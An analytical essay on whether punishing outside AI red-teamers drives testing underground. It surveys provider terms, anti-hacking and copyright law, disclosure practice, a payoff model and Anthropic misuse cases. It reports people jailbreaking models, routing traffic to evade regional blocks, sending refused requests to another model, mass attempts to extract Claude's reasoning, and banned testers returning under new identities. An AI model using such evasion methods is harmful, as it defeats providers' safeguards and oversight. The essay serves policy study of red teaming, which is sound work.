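# Does punishing researchers who test AI systems openly drive testing underground?

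## What open testing is, and how testers get punished

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults before others exploit them. AI companies red-team their own models, and outsiders test them too, including academics, artists, hobbyists and security firms. Some of these outsiders work under their own names and publish what they find. Outside testing often breaks the company's terms of use, and the company can respond by closing the tester's account or going to court. Testers who hide their identity are harder to punish, so critics argue that the penalties leave AI testing mostly to them. Defenders reply that the rules must apply to everyone who attacks a system, whatever their motive. A third group would allow only approved testers.

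A tester who finds a flaw in an AI system can keep it private and hope to keep the account, or publish it and give the company their name and a record of the testing. The artist Reid Southen faced this choice after finding what Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called a "visual plagiarism problem" in the image generator Midjourney, and the two published the finding. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which Southen co-signed, reports that Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or justification. Southen soon lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues also knew of researchers whom OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Inflection had suspended during public-interest work, but withheld most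 of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

### What makes a test open

In computer security, a red team is a group that an organization authorizes to imitate an attacker. Longpre and colleagues point out that AI researchers use the term more loosely, to include outsiders who test without the company's consent. Those outsiders may still be doing good-faith research, which means testing to find and fix faults while taking care to avoid harm. Some run field studies, which are tests in a real setting, such as a live forum or software project, instead of a laboratory.

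An open tester tests under their real name and reports the findings to the company or the public. A hidden tester conceals their identity, the activity or the findings from both. These definitions leave a lot of middle ground, because a tester can give their name, give notice before the test, report to the company afterwards, or publish, and can do any of these without the others. Someone who posts a working attack on social media under a pseudonym has only published. A consultant may report a fault under their own name but never publish because of a confidentiality agreement. Academics who run a field study on a forum may sign the eventual paper but not tell the forum or its users beforehand, since a warning would change the behavior they want to observe.

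Security researchers combine these acts in a standard process called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *Vulnerability Disclosure + Research Law* (Huber and Chan, 2025), a presentation from Boston University's law school, describes a process in which the researcher tells the company privately, waits 90 to 180 days or more while it prepares a repair, and then publishes a technical paper. This requires someone at the company who will take the report, and AI developers don't always have one. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety restrictions. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several of the large developers before release. Even with those contacts, Gleave writes, the companies listen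 but dispute how serious a finding is and do not guarantee that they will act on it.

Longpre and colleagues heard of researchers who, for lack of guidance, shared their findings only with close personal contacts. Those contacts know who did the work, but the company and the public don't know it happened, so it counts as hidden testing even though nobody used a false name.

### The sanctions

Account suspension is the quickest sanction because the company imposes it alone. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn, throttle, suspend or terminate users if it suspects a violation. The *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI and the maker of the chatbot Grok, goes further. It allows the company to cut a user off without notice, at its sole discretion, and without a refund unless the law requires one. By contrast, Google's terms of service (2026) require a material or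 repeated breach, or conduct that causes harm or liability, and promise advance notice when reasonably possible.

A tester's prompts alone can trigger a suspension. Google's help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for attempts to get around its safety protections. A company that monitors prompts can catch testers who have published nothing, even if they use a pseudonym on the account. The consequences of a suspension vary. Academics often use the same account for all their other work on a model, and Longpre and colleagues thought the risk of losing it might dissuade many from testing at all. They also noted in 2024 that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

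A user who accepts the terms of service enters a contract, so a company can also pursue a tester for breaching it. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), most disputes go to a private arbitrator unless the user opts out within 30 days, but either side may still ask a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of the service. DeepSeek (2026), the Chinese developer, requires users who break its terms to compensate it for its losses, including attorney fees, travel expenses and the cost of gathering evidence. SpaceXSI makes users cover claims and legal fees that arise from a violation. Midjourney had the bluntest wording, and it concerned intellectual property infringement, the subject of Southen's tests. The company wrote in 2023 that if users knowingly infringe someone's intellectual property and cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

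Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US federal anti-hacking statute, companies can sue and prosecutors can charge a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds their authorized access, and thereby obtains information. The law covers almost any computer, and many US states have similar statutes. Huber and Chan consider people safe if they work on their own devices, have permission, or reach only resources that are public or that their own valid credentials open. Someone who logs in to a chatbot with their own account and types a hostile prompt closely resembles the last group. Still, Longpre and colleagues think a developer could sue on the ground that the tester used the model in an unintended way, though they concede that the legal analysis of attacks on AI models is complicated. They cite OpenAI's attempt to have the New York Times's copyright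 suit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act creates liability for anyone who bypasses a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as encryption, code signing or a CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to screen out bots. The copyright owner can sue, and prosecutors can bring charges if the person acted willfully and for commercial or private financial gain. Huber and Chan list good-faith security research among the activities that do not create liability. It is much less clear whether testing an image generator for bias or plagiarism counts as security research, and by 2024 there was already a petition for a separate exemption covering research on bias in generative AI.

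Criminal law on content differs from everything above because the offense lies in what the model produces. In some jurisdictions it can be illegal to knowingly ask a model for certain material, especially images and video, and Longpre and colleagues stress that a red-teaming purpose does not necessarily change that. A developer cannot waive this liability, even for someone testing whether an image model will produce child sexual abuse material. The developer may itself alert the authorities, since OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all commit in their policies to reporting such material when they detect it.

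Finally, universities and employers can discipline their own people, even those who haven't broken a company's terms. A university can act when a researcher skips ethics review or departs from what the reviewers approved, and an employer can act when a member of staff tests without permission or discloses confidential material. Ethics review covers a wide range of work. For *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) obtained approval from the University of Bath for a project that consisted of reading published terms of service. Field studies are more exposed to discipline than most other tests, since ethics committees exist to protect the people whom researchers study. Anonymous hobbyists don't face this kind of discipline, because it depends on the tester having a known name and an institution.

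### What the providers' terms say about research

Davidson and colleagues compared the terms of five providers of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. In November 2025 they collected the documents of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, listed Anthropic's clauses individually because they were the most extensive, and checked the other four sets against them. They found 15 broad categories of restriction. Anthropic's terms included all 15, and xAI's included seven. Only four categories appeared in every set: illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, child safety, and abuse of the platform. The platform-abuse clauses often banned breaching the model's guardrails.

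Much of the trouble Davidson and colleagues identify for researchers comes from clauses aimed at other people. Anthropic forbids systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but much ordinary psychology research does this. OpenAI forbids classifying individuals by their social behavior or personal traits, which is a large part of computational social science. Bans on passing a chatbot off as a human also cover experiments that compare the two, and psychologists who deceive participants cannot tell whether Anthropic's rules on deceptive techniques apply to them. OpenAI requires prior review of national security work, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link to a way of requesting it. They conclude that research on breaking guardrails "would be prohibited". They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would expressly permit genuine research under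 ethical oversight.

The group read only documents. It did not interview affected researchers and had no figures on how often companies enforce the clauses, so the study establishes what a company could punish but not whether companies do so in practice. All five companies have since issued newer versions of their terms. Anthropic's dates from 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, a tracker of company terms. The emotion and profiling clauses remain. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and SpaceXSI's acceptable use policy (2026) are now at least as explicit about attacking the models themselves as the other three companies' rules.

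| Provider and date of terms | What a tester may not do | Exception | After a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | "Unsolicited safety testing"; "circumventing our safeguards" | Case-by-case approval for specific partners | Appeal possible |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Intentionally bypass guardrails, for example by jailbreaking | Prior authorization | No return through a new account or someone else's |
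| Google, July 2026 | "Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" | Google's own safety and bug testing programs | Appeal possible |
| SpaceXSI, August 2026 | The same three acts; circumvent safeguards | Place on an "official Red Team", or written consent | No return for removed users; appeal by email |
| DeepSeek, March 2026 | Probe, scan or test for vulnerabilities in its software or network | Permission | Company may refuse re-registration |

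OpenAI's wording is the broadest because it covers testing itself. A nurse who asks ChatGPT ordinary questions to see whether it gives dangerous advice circumvents no safeguards, but the test is still unsolicited. Elsewhere in the same policy, OpenAI allows "research" and "model evaluation and benchmarking" within the policy's boundaries, but it does not define where evaluation stops and unsolicited safety testing starts. The clause was already in a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from 7 November 2025. Researchers who pay for access as business customers are no freer, since OpenAI also bars them by contract from bypassing its "safety mitigations".

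DeepSeek's clause seems aimed at network intruders, and it is uncertain whether a clever prompt counts as probing a "software system". A catch-all ban on endangering the company's models could cover such prompts, but DeepSeek expressly lets users apply outputs to academic research. Google says in its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) that it "may make exceptions" on scientific or educational grounds, which helps a researcher who is already in trouble more than one who is deciding whether to begin. SpaceXSI now requires written consent, whereas in an earlier version of the policy xAI required only its own "official blessing".

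Davidson and colleagues' conclusion therefore needs a qualification. On paper, these companies forbid red teaming without permission, but all of them allow some of it with permission. Whether a test is allowed depends on notice beforehand, the one part of openness that the usual idea of an open tester leaves out. No clause in the table gives a tester better terms for using a real name, reporting the fault or publishing it. Companies that reward such conduct do so in separate promises, known as safe harbors. Google does treat concealment as a separate abuse, since its terms forbid users to hide who they are "in order to violate these terms".

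Field studies can also break model providers' rules against passing AI off as human. Anthropic forbids using fake personas or accounts to convince people that they are interacting with a human when they are not, and Google forbids misleading others into thinking that a person wrote AI-generated content. A researcher who has a model post comments in a live forum without disclosing that they are AI-generated therefore breaks the provider's terms, whatever the forum's rules.

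### Four ways to respond

A tester who has met one of these sanctions, or fears one, can carry on openly, stop, hide, or move elsewhere.

A suspended tester can appeal, but if the appeal fails, it is hard to carry on openly. Testing an Anthropic model after that through a second account, or through a colleague's, is a new violation, and SpaceXSI bars everyone it has removed. On those systems, a banned tester can continue without further permission only if the company doesn't recognize them, so even a tester who wanted to stay open has a practical reason to hide. Testers who have only been warned, or have only heard of other people's bans, are freer to continue as before.

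Displacement, or moving elsewhere, often means switching to a model that anyone can download. Longpre and colleagues say Meta's Llama models are popular because researchers can attack them on a local computer, with no account to lose. Such work can be entirely open and published under the researcher's name, but it tests a different system from the products that millions of people use. Researchers would rather test those products, because faults in them do harm at once and an attack that succeeds on a downloaded model may not work on them.

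Testers go underground when they hide their testing. Moving elsewhere counts only if they also keep the work or its results from the company and the public. Stopping does not count, although it can make the remaining testers look more secretive as a group. Suppose that 60 people test a model openly and 40 in secret, and that 30 of the open testers then quit. The hidden share rises from 40 percent to 57 percent (40 of 70), even though nobody has gone underground. This is a selection effect, because the mix of testers has changed while each remaining tester behaves as before. If the same 30 people had hidden their testing instead, the hidden share would be 70 percent and the amount of secret testing would have grown by three quarters. Punishment could therefore leave mostly hidden testers without having driven anyone underground.

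Hiding and stopping also cause different losses. A tester who hides still knows about the fault and may sell it, misuse it or pass it on quietly, but if the tester stops, the fault can stay unknown until someone else finds it, possibly someone with worse intentions. Some researchers stop only partly; Longpre and colleagues describe people who wait for someone else to go first, or who test text when images would be more revealing, because they expect less trouble. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which people leave useful and lawful work undone or unreported for fear of a sanction. It is hard to measure because people who stop leave little evidence. Longpre and colleagues drew their observations from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do safety research, and acknowledged that their sample left out people already deterred by uncertainty about legal liability.

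## The case that punishing open testers leaves mostly hidden ones

People made this argument about computer security before they applied it to generative AI. In *Support for Security Research* (2018), more than fifty security experts, journalists and lawyers wrote that researchers hesitate to report weaknesses to companies because they fear legal retribution. They thought this fear encourages people to publish flaws anonymously instead of coordinating with the company. Longpre and colleagues made the first full case about generative AI in 2024, in a paper with 23 authors. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues restated it in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), whose 34 authors included lawyers, security specialists and people from Google and Microsoft.

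According to this argument, reporting a fault tells the company who found it, so sanctions fall mostly on people who report. Cautious testers and those with a reputation to lose then stop testing, and the people who continue report less. Faults stay unfixed because companies never hear of them.

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues warned of a "mismatch" in which good-faith testers stay away from faults that malicious users keep exploiting. They did not claim that hidden testers end up in the majority, or estimate how much testing is hidden.

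### Why reporting attracts sanctions

Most official channels for reporting AI faults do not offer anonymity. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of these channels and found only three that did. Anthropic's form was one of them, but Google's and both of OpenAI's were not. Testers can still post faults on social media under a pseudonym, but the channels that companies ask them to use usually identify them.

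Even a private report can bring a reply from a lawyer. *Vulnerability Disclosure Deja Vu* (Moussouris, 2015) describes how the security consultancy IOActive tried to warn a digital lock manufacturer about flaws before publishing them. According to press reports, the manufacturer answered through lawyers who mentioned the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) describes a later case, in which MIT researchers identified flaws in the mobile voting app Voatz in 2020. The company denied the findings, withdrew its legal protections for independent researchers and, by some accounts, reported one of the researchers to the FBI.

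Publishing also creates legal risks. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, interviewed dozens of computer science researchers in the United States and Britain, along with lawyers and other professionals who had together helped thousands more. The researchers named contract law most often, because essential work can breach the terms of service of the system under study. They also named defamation, since a company can claim that a negative finding is false and damages its reputation. Testers avoid the defamation risk if they keep their findings to themselves. Concealment can lower the chance of punishment, but it can also raise the penalty, because researchers who open accounts with false information may face accusations of fraud.

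The evidence is weaker for AI companies. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), written by six of the 2024 paper's authors, says that these companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by "suspending researchers who report flaws". The 2024 paper didn't describe the suspensions in enough detail to show whether the companies were reacting to the reports or to the prompts. If they were reacting to the prompts, testers could not have avoided suspension by keeping their findings private. Still, a tester with a throwaway account would have had less to lose than an academic who needed their account for other research.

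### Who stops testing

Longpre and colleagues observed that researchers who wait for someone else to go first also model their tests on what that person did. Important work may be delayed if nobody goes first.

Besides choosing text over images, researchers who don't know how a company will react may study mild prompt attacks instead of offensive or dangerous ones, or avoid tool use, where the model operates other software. Longpre and colleagues describe this as an incentive to tackle the wrong problems. Counting testers would miss this shift to safer topics, because these researchers still test openly and drop only the riskier tests.

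Security researchers gave Pisaniello and colleagues similar accounts of abandoning projects and avoiding topics. Others persevered, and some felt a duty to report vulnerabilities, even ones they had found by accident. People who had worked in both industry and universities generally felt better protected in industry. One participant warned that university lawyers "are not there to protect the researcher."

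Well-known testers may not be the ones who withdraw, because a reputation can bring protection as well as exposure. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped researchers get into its access programs, while applicants without connections might never hear back. A lawyer told Pisaniello and colleagues that companies often drop a threat as soon as the researcher has a lawyer. This suggests that the most exposed testers are those who work under their real names without connections or legal help. One interviewee, who received legal threats over graduate school research, was too frightened to eat and lost weight.

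Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who did the research anyway, so the 2024 paper probably understates how many people withdrew. However, the paper campaigned for protections for researchers like those who wrote it, and it conceded that its proposals needed "more robust engagement with counterarguments" and more empirical study. Its observations are good evidence that chilling effects occur, but not of how common they are.

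### What goes unreported

Longpre and colleagues found that when testers share their findings only with close contacts, the work becomes harder to reproduce and disclosure comes late, especially for the most sensitive findings. But they attributed this to a lack of guidance, which they thought could also lead people to share too broadly. Clearer rules might solve the problem even if companies kept punishing people who broke them.

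Fear of punishment plays a more obvious part in what Pisaniello and colleagues call stockpiling, in which researchers keep the vulnerabilities they find secret to avoid legal consequences. A stockpile makes its owner a target for hacking, bribery and coercion. One researcher said a mysterious person had offered a large sum for the stockpile and for silence. The researcher reported turning it down, but only after thinking hard about "life-changing money".

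Other researchers publish without the company's cooperation. In May 2026 someone using the name Nightmare Eclipse released a series of unpatched Windows vulnerabilities, with code for exploiting them. The researcher said Microsoft had received the details first and had then deleted the account used to report bugs. Microsoft said the disclosure was not properly coordinated, accused the researcher of enabling criminal activity and hinted at involving law enforcement. It later said it did not intend to pursue people for conducting or publishing security research. Simpson, a former federal prosecutor, uses the dispute to argue that researchers who fear legal exposure may stay silent, delay or go around the company. But Microsoft's threat cannot have caused the publication, because it came afterward, though the account deletion could have if it happened as the researcher alleges.

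Some reports go missing for reasons other than punishment, so a company that stopped banning testers would still lose some. For the 2026 survey, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations and found that many AI researchers did not know about existing reporting routes, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic, or did not know which route applied to a given flaw. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and a person whose finding affected several developers had to report it to each one separately.

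In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a summary of the 2025 paper, Longpre and Appel write that many researchers either do not report flaws or tell only one of the affected developers. They blame the lack of legal protection for researchers and the lack of a system for distributing findings. Telling only one developer is a problem because similar models often have the same flaw. Longpre and Appel give no figures, however, and do not try to separate the effect of legal fears from that of poor reporting forms.

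The final step, from missing reports to unfixed faults, rests on the idea that attackers don't need the reports. Moussouris writes that only attackers and criminals benefit when researchers are afraid to come forward, and quotes the nineteenth-century locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs, who thought rogues already knew far more about their trade than anyone could teach them. HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in the matter because it connects companies with outside testers, warned in January 2026 that legal ambiguity can slow the discovery of flaws in AI systems.

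The harm from an unreported fault depends partly on whether the company would have found it anyway. If its own staff find the fault a month later, the missing report only delays the repair. But Longpre and colleagues doubted in 2024 that in-house teams were large or diverse enough to represent users around the world. They listed many faults that outsiders had found after release, including ways to get past a model's restrictions in less widely supported languages. A report also achieves little if the company disputes it and does nothing, which Gleave described as a risk even at developers with a channel for reporting faults.

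### A worked example

Whether a sanction makes people stop or hide depends on what they get out of testing. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how. Suppose that a test is worth T to the tester even if nobody knows who did it. Testing under a real name adds credit worth N, such as a publication or a better reputation. Hiding costs h in effort and inconvenience. A sanction costs the tester S, and its probability is 0.5 for an open tester and 0.1 for a hidden one. The expected payoffs are:

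- Open testing: T + N − 0.5S
- Hidden testing: T − h − 0.1S
- Stopping: 0

Each person chooses the option with the highest payoff. An academic might value the test at 2 and the credit at 4, while a tester with private motives, such as curiosity or money, might value the test at 5 and the credit at 1. Hiding lowers each person's payoff by 1.

| | Academic (T = 2, N = 4) | Privately motivated tester (T = 5, N = 1) |
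|---|---|---|
| Open testing, S = 4 | **4** | **4** |
| Hidden testing, S = 4 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Open testing, S = 15 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Hidden testing, S = 15 | −0.5 | **2.5** |

At a sanction of S = 4, the academic and the privately motivated tester both test openly. At S = 15, both would lose by testing openly. The academic, who valued testing mostly for the credit, would also lose by hiding, and so stops testing. The privately motivated tester gives up little by going without credit, and so tests in secret. With 70 academics and 30 privately motivated testers who each run one test, the higher sanction replaces 100 open tests with 30 hidden ones. Total testing falls by 70 percent, and all the testing that remains is hidden.

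The general condition for hiding has two parts. A tester prefers hiding to testing openly if T − h − 0.1S is greater than T + N − 0.5S. The T on each side cancels, which leaves S > (N + h)/0.4, where 0.4 is the gap between the two probabilities of punishment. A tester prefers hiding to stopping if T − h is greater than 0.1S. People therefore hide only when the sanction falls between two limits:

(N + h)/0.4 < S < (T − h)/0.1

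The privately motivated tester hides when the sanction is between 5 and 40. For the academic, the lower limit is 12.5 and the upper limit is 10, so no sanction satisfies both and the academic never hides. Hiding cuts the risk of punishment to one fifth, but it cuts the value of the academic's test even further, to one sixth (1 out of 6). The privately motivated tester keeps two thirds of the value (4 out of 6).

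| Sanction | Open tests | Hidden tests | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 to 12 | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| 12 to 40 | 0 | 30 | 100% |
| Above 40 | 0 | 0 | No tests |

The number of hidden tests and their share of the total rise for different reasons. When the sanction passes 5, the number rises from zero to 30 because some people who tested openly start testing in secret. When it passes 12, the share rises from 30 to 100 percent because the academics stop testing, which is a selection effect. The number of hidden tests does not increase. A sanction above 40 ends all testing, including hidden testing.

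Small changes in the assumptions can change the outcome. If a hidden tester's risk were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the academic would hide at S = 15, with a payoff of 0.25, and all 100 tests would continue in secret. If the company caught hidden testers as often as open ones, hiding would never be the better choice, and the same sanction would stop all testing. Real testers also vary more than these two types. An academic who valued the credit at 7 would keep testing openly at S = 15, much as some researchers in the interviews persevered. The model also counts tests, not reports, so it treats a person who stockpiles a fault like one who publishes it anonymously, even though publication lets the company learn about the fault.

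### Why a lower penalty for reporting need not weaken deterrence

At S = 15, an open tester in this model expects to lose 7.5 to sanctions, five times the 1.5 that a hidden tester expects to lose. For ordinary offenses, economists who study law enforcement instead recommend lower penalties for people who turn themselves in. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, proved that an authority can lower these penalties without encouraging the offense.

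In their basic model, each person decides whether to commit a harmful act, and people differ in how much they would gain from it. The authority examines people with probability p and imposes a penalty s on those it finds guilty, so a person commits the act only if the gain is at least ps, the expected penalty. The authority then offers anyone who confesses a smaller but certain penalty r, with no examination. Offenders accept if r is no more than ps. If the authority sets r equal to ps, confessing carries the same expected penalty as keeping quiet, so the same people commit the act as before, but now they report it.

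For example, a 10 percent chance of a $1,000 fine has an expected cost of $100. If the authority charges $100 for a confession, the deal doesn't change who commits the act. Someone who would gain $150 still does it, and someone who would gain $50 still doesn't. But the authority no longer has to examine the people who confess, and offenders who dislike risk can pay a certain $100 instead of risking a $1,000 fine. Kaplow and Shavell thought the result also applied to private arrangements, such as an employer's leniency toward staff who admit to drug use.

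An AI company could use the same principle. If it kept the sanction for hidden testers at 15 but cut it to 7 for open ones, the expected loss for open testers would fall to 3.5. The privately motivated tester would then get 2.5 from either choice, and the academic would get 2.5 from testing openly and resume testing. With the slightest further cut, all 100 people would test in the open, and privately motivated testers would face essentially the same deterrent as before. Open testers can bear a larger expected loss than the 1.5 that hidden testers face because they also gain credit and avoid the trouble of hiding.

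The analogy fails partly because Kaplow and Shavell assume that the act is harmful, so they count it as a success when the discount leaves the number of acts unchanged. In the AI example, the discount brings 70 academics back to testing, which is good only if their tests do more good than harm. If testing is useful and does no damage, the company has no reason to deter it and should give open testers no penalty, or even a reward. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that rewards for telling the truth and for not doing harm might improve their scheme, but they leave these rewards out of their model.

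A confession is also valuable for a different reason than a fault report. In the model, it saves the authority the cost of an examination, whereas a fault report mainly helps by describing something the company can fix. Kaplow and Shavell come closest to this second kind of value in another footnote, where they note that early word of a toxic spill may help limit its effects.

An AI company may not save on enforcement when testers report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell point out that self-reporting saves little if the authority relies on monitoring, as when police watch a road for traffic violations. The officers have to stay even if some drivers confess, because others might not. Similarly, a company that scans prompts automatically has to keep scanning for malicious users however many good-faith testers come forward.

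A discount also works poorly on the people companies most want to catch. Kaplow and Shavell note that offenders might not report themselves if they know they are unlikely to be detected. If the privately motivated tester were skilled enough to cut the risk of punishment to 1 percent, the expected penalty for hiding would be only 0.15, so testing openly at an expected loss of 3.5 would not be tempting. An attacker who plans to exploit or sell a fault has another reason to keep quiet, even with complete immunity, because the company can fix the fault once it knows about it.

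## The case for enforcing the rules on everyone

Malicious attackers won't report themselves even if offered immunity, so a company has to find them by watching how people use its model. Defenders of uniform enforcement conclude that the company should block and penalize every attack it hasn't approved, including attacks by people who later publish under their own names. This position appears mostly in AI companies' policies and threat reports, and in trade groups' objections to legal exemptions for researchers.

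Researchers wanted an exemption from Section 1201, the law against bypassing access controls, so that they could test whether AI systems were trustworthy. At the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), Morgan Reed, president of the software trade group ACT | The App Association, opposed the request. Reed said that if you don't contact the company before testing, "you are essentially a potentially malicious hacker". Reed considered it good security practice to stop such a person from reusing a credit card or email address, and said anyone defending a system would be remiss not to put up "every possible barrier".

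By this standard, publishing comes too late, because the company has to respond during the attack. Anthropic applies a similar standard in its usage policy. People may use Claude, the company's AI model, to look for weaknesses in a computer system if they own it, have the owner's permission or are in an authorized bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting faults. Jailbreaking Claude itself requires Anthropic's permission. A company can check someone's permission much more easily than their motive.

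### Harm that publication can't undo

Some tests hurt people outside the dispute between the tester and the company. Steven Englund, a lawyer for film, music, video game and news groups, told the Copyright Office that online services limit accounts and request rates to share capacity among users. People who exceed the limits, he said, may be "taking scarce resources away from other users". Longpre replied that the researchers they knew of paid for their accounts and used the systems normally. That reply works well for researchers who type prompts by hand, but less well for automated attacks that send thousands of prompts.

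Privacy is a more serious problem. A stranger whose personal data a tester extracts from a model loses some privacy whether or not the tester publishes a paper, and so does someone who takes part in a field study without knowing it. In an earlier round of exemptions, the App Association made the related argument that technical locks protect users' data from "nefarious actors". Other opponents of the AI exemption warned of piracy and more cyberattacks, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hacking Exemption Strongly Opposed by Tech, Publishing Groups* (2024).

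A model's answer can also be dangerous in itself. A tester who gets a model to explain how to make a virus spread more easily now has the explanation, and someone else could steal it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes a similar point about bird flu research, which can produce knowledge that others misuse, or lead to a laboratory accident, even if the scientist means well.

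Publishing an attack can add to the harm because other people can copy it. In the same report, Anthropic describes criminals who rush to exploit known software flaws before everyone has installed the fix. One extortionist also appeared to search bug bounty reports for information about particular targets. Moussouris replied, borrowing from the locksmith Hobbs, that rogues already know their trade, but many of today's attackers aren't experts. Anthropic found individuals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, partly because anyone can download tools that automate much of an attack. If less skilled people can use a published attack, publishing one carries more risk than it did in Hobbs's time.

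These arguments don't apply equally to every test. A nurse who checks whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice exposes nobody's data and teaches attackers very little. Even for riskier tests, a company could penalize only the harmful step. Longpre and colleagues propose rules of this kind. Testers would wait the usual period before publishing a fault, and would keep the details confidential for longer if releasing them would break the law.

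### Research as a cover story

If researchers are exempt from the rules, other people have a reason to claim to be researchers. At the hearing, Reed asked what would happen if a company red-teamed a rival's model and then trained its own model on what it had extracted. Rivals do extract this kind of material. Anthropic says it disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs to copy Claude's abilities. One unauthorized lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

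An academic who wanted to measure how well Claude protects its reasoning could have run the first part of that experiment. The attack could be told apart from a test only when the lab used the results. But the labs generally got access through fake accounts and stolen credentials, and Anthropic doesn't report that they claimed to be doing safety research, so the episode doesn't show that an exemption would have helped them.

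The extortionist is a better example of someone using research as cover. Anthropic suspected this person was an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. The extortionist claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. This is only one case, and it rests on a criminal's own account.

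Banned researchers can also behave much like criminals. Harley Geiger, who coordinates the Hacking Policy Council and supported the exemption, described a researcher who loses an account while testing for discrimination, then returns with a new username, email address and credit card, and uses software that keeps changing their internet address. A company that sees this has good reason to suspect fraud. But it is also partly to blame, since the researcher in Geiger's example began to hide only after the suspension.

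### Can a company recognize good faith?

Anthropic's report, published in September 2026, includes five biology cases that show how little a company can learn about motive from the requests it receives. The first began in May 2026, when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which genetically alters an organism to give it new or enhanced properties. The applicants wanted to study how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity, and planned to select the most harmful versions in live animals. The work could help scientists develop vaccines, but it could also make the virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they intended to do the work at a military institute.

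Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform sent its traffic through the United States to get around the regional block, and used a service that retained no data, which hid the content. Its developers had also built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

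The other four cases were similarly ambiguous.

| Work | What the user concealed | Possible benefit | Response of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya grant application | Location and content | Vaccines and treatments | Blocked the requests |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Location and identity | Early warning of pandemic strains | Kept the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Grant application on the smallpox virus family | Identity, behind an account that over a dozen customers shared | Weakened viruses | Allowed it |
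| Catalog of animal venoms | Location | Painkillers and antidepressants | Largely allowed it |
| Redesign of toxins | Location, and the names of the agents in progress reports | New medicines | Largely allowed it |

Anthropic identified the users as working scientists and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm". Volz reported for the New York Times, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate. Anthropic concluded that in highly technical fields "it is not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user". Users themselves may not know the full purpose of their work. The company cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

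The cases are strong evidence that a company can't infer motive from technical requests alone, but weaker evidence for punishing open testers. None of the scientists was testing Claude for faults, and all of them concealed something that an open tester would normally disclose. Anthropic also didn't need to determine motive before it acted. In the venom and toxin cases, it banned the users for getting around its regional restrictions.

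Context helped Anthropic judge the users' purpose when their requests did not. The military institute, the disguised traffic and the deliberately vague progress reports all made the company more suspicious. A tester who gives a real name, a research plan and a university contact provides similar context that the company can check. Some people would lie about these details, but checking them is still easier than guessing a stranger's purpose from a prompt.

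### Judging conduct afterwards

Longpre and colleagues propose judging testers by their conduct, which avoids the problem of motive. Good-faith testers would stay within the systems that the company had opened to testing, report faults promptly and avoid disrupting the service. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. To get legal protection, they would have to be able to justify their conduct in court afterwards. Malicious users would fail this test, so Longpre and colleagues think the protection would not enable more misuse than there is already.

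None of the five biology users would have qualified. The extortionist is a harder case because the bug reports may have followed every rule, and only someone who also knew about the break-ins could have rejected the claim of good faith. A company that sees only its own systems might not know about them. Judging conduct afterwards works better than guessing at motive in advance, but it depends on what investigators can find out.

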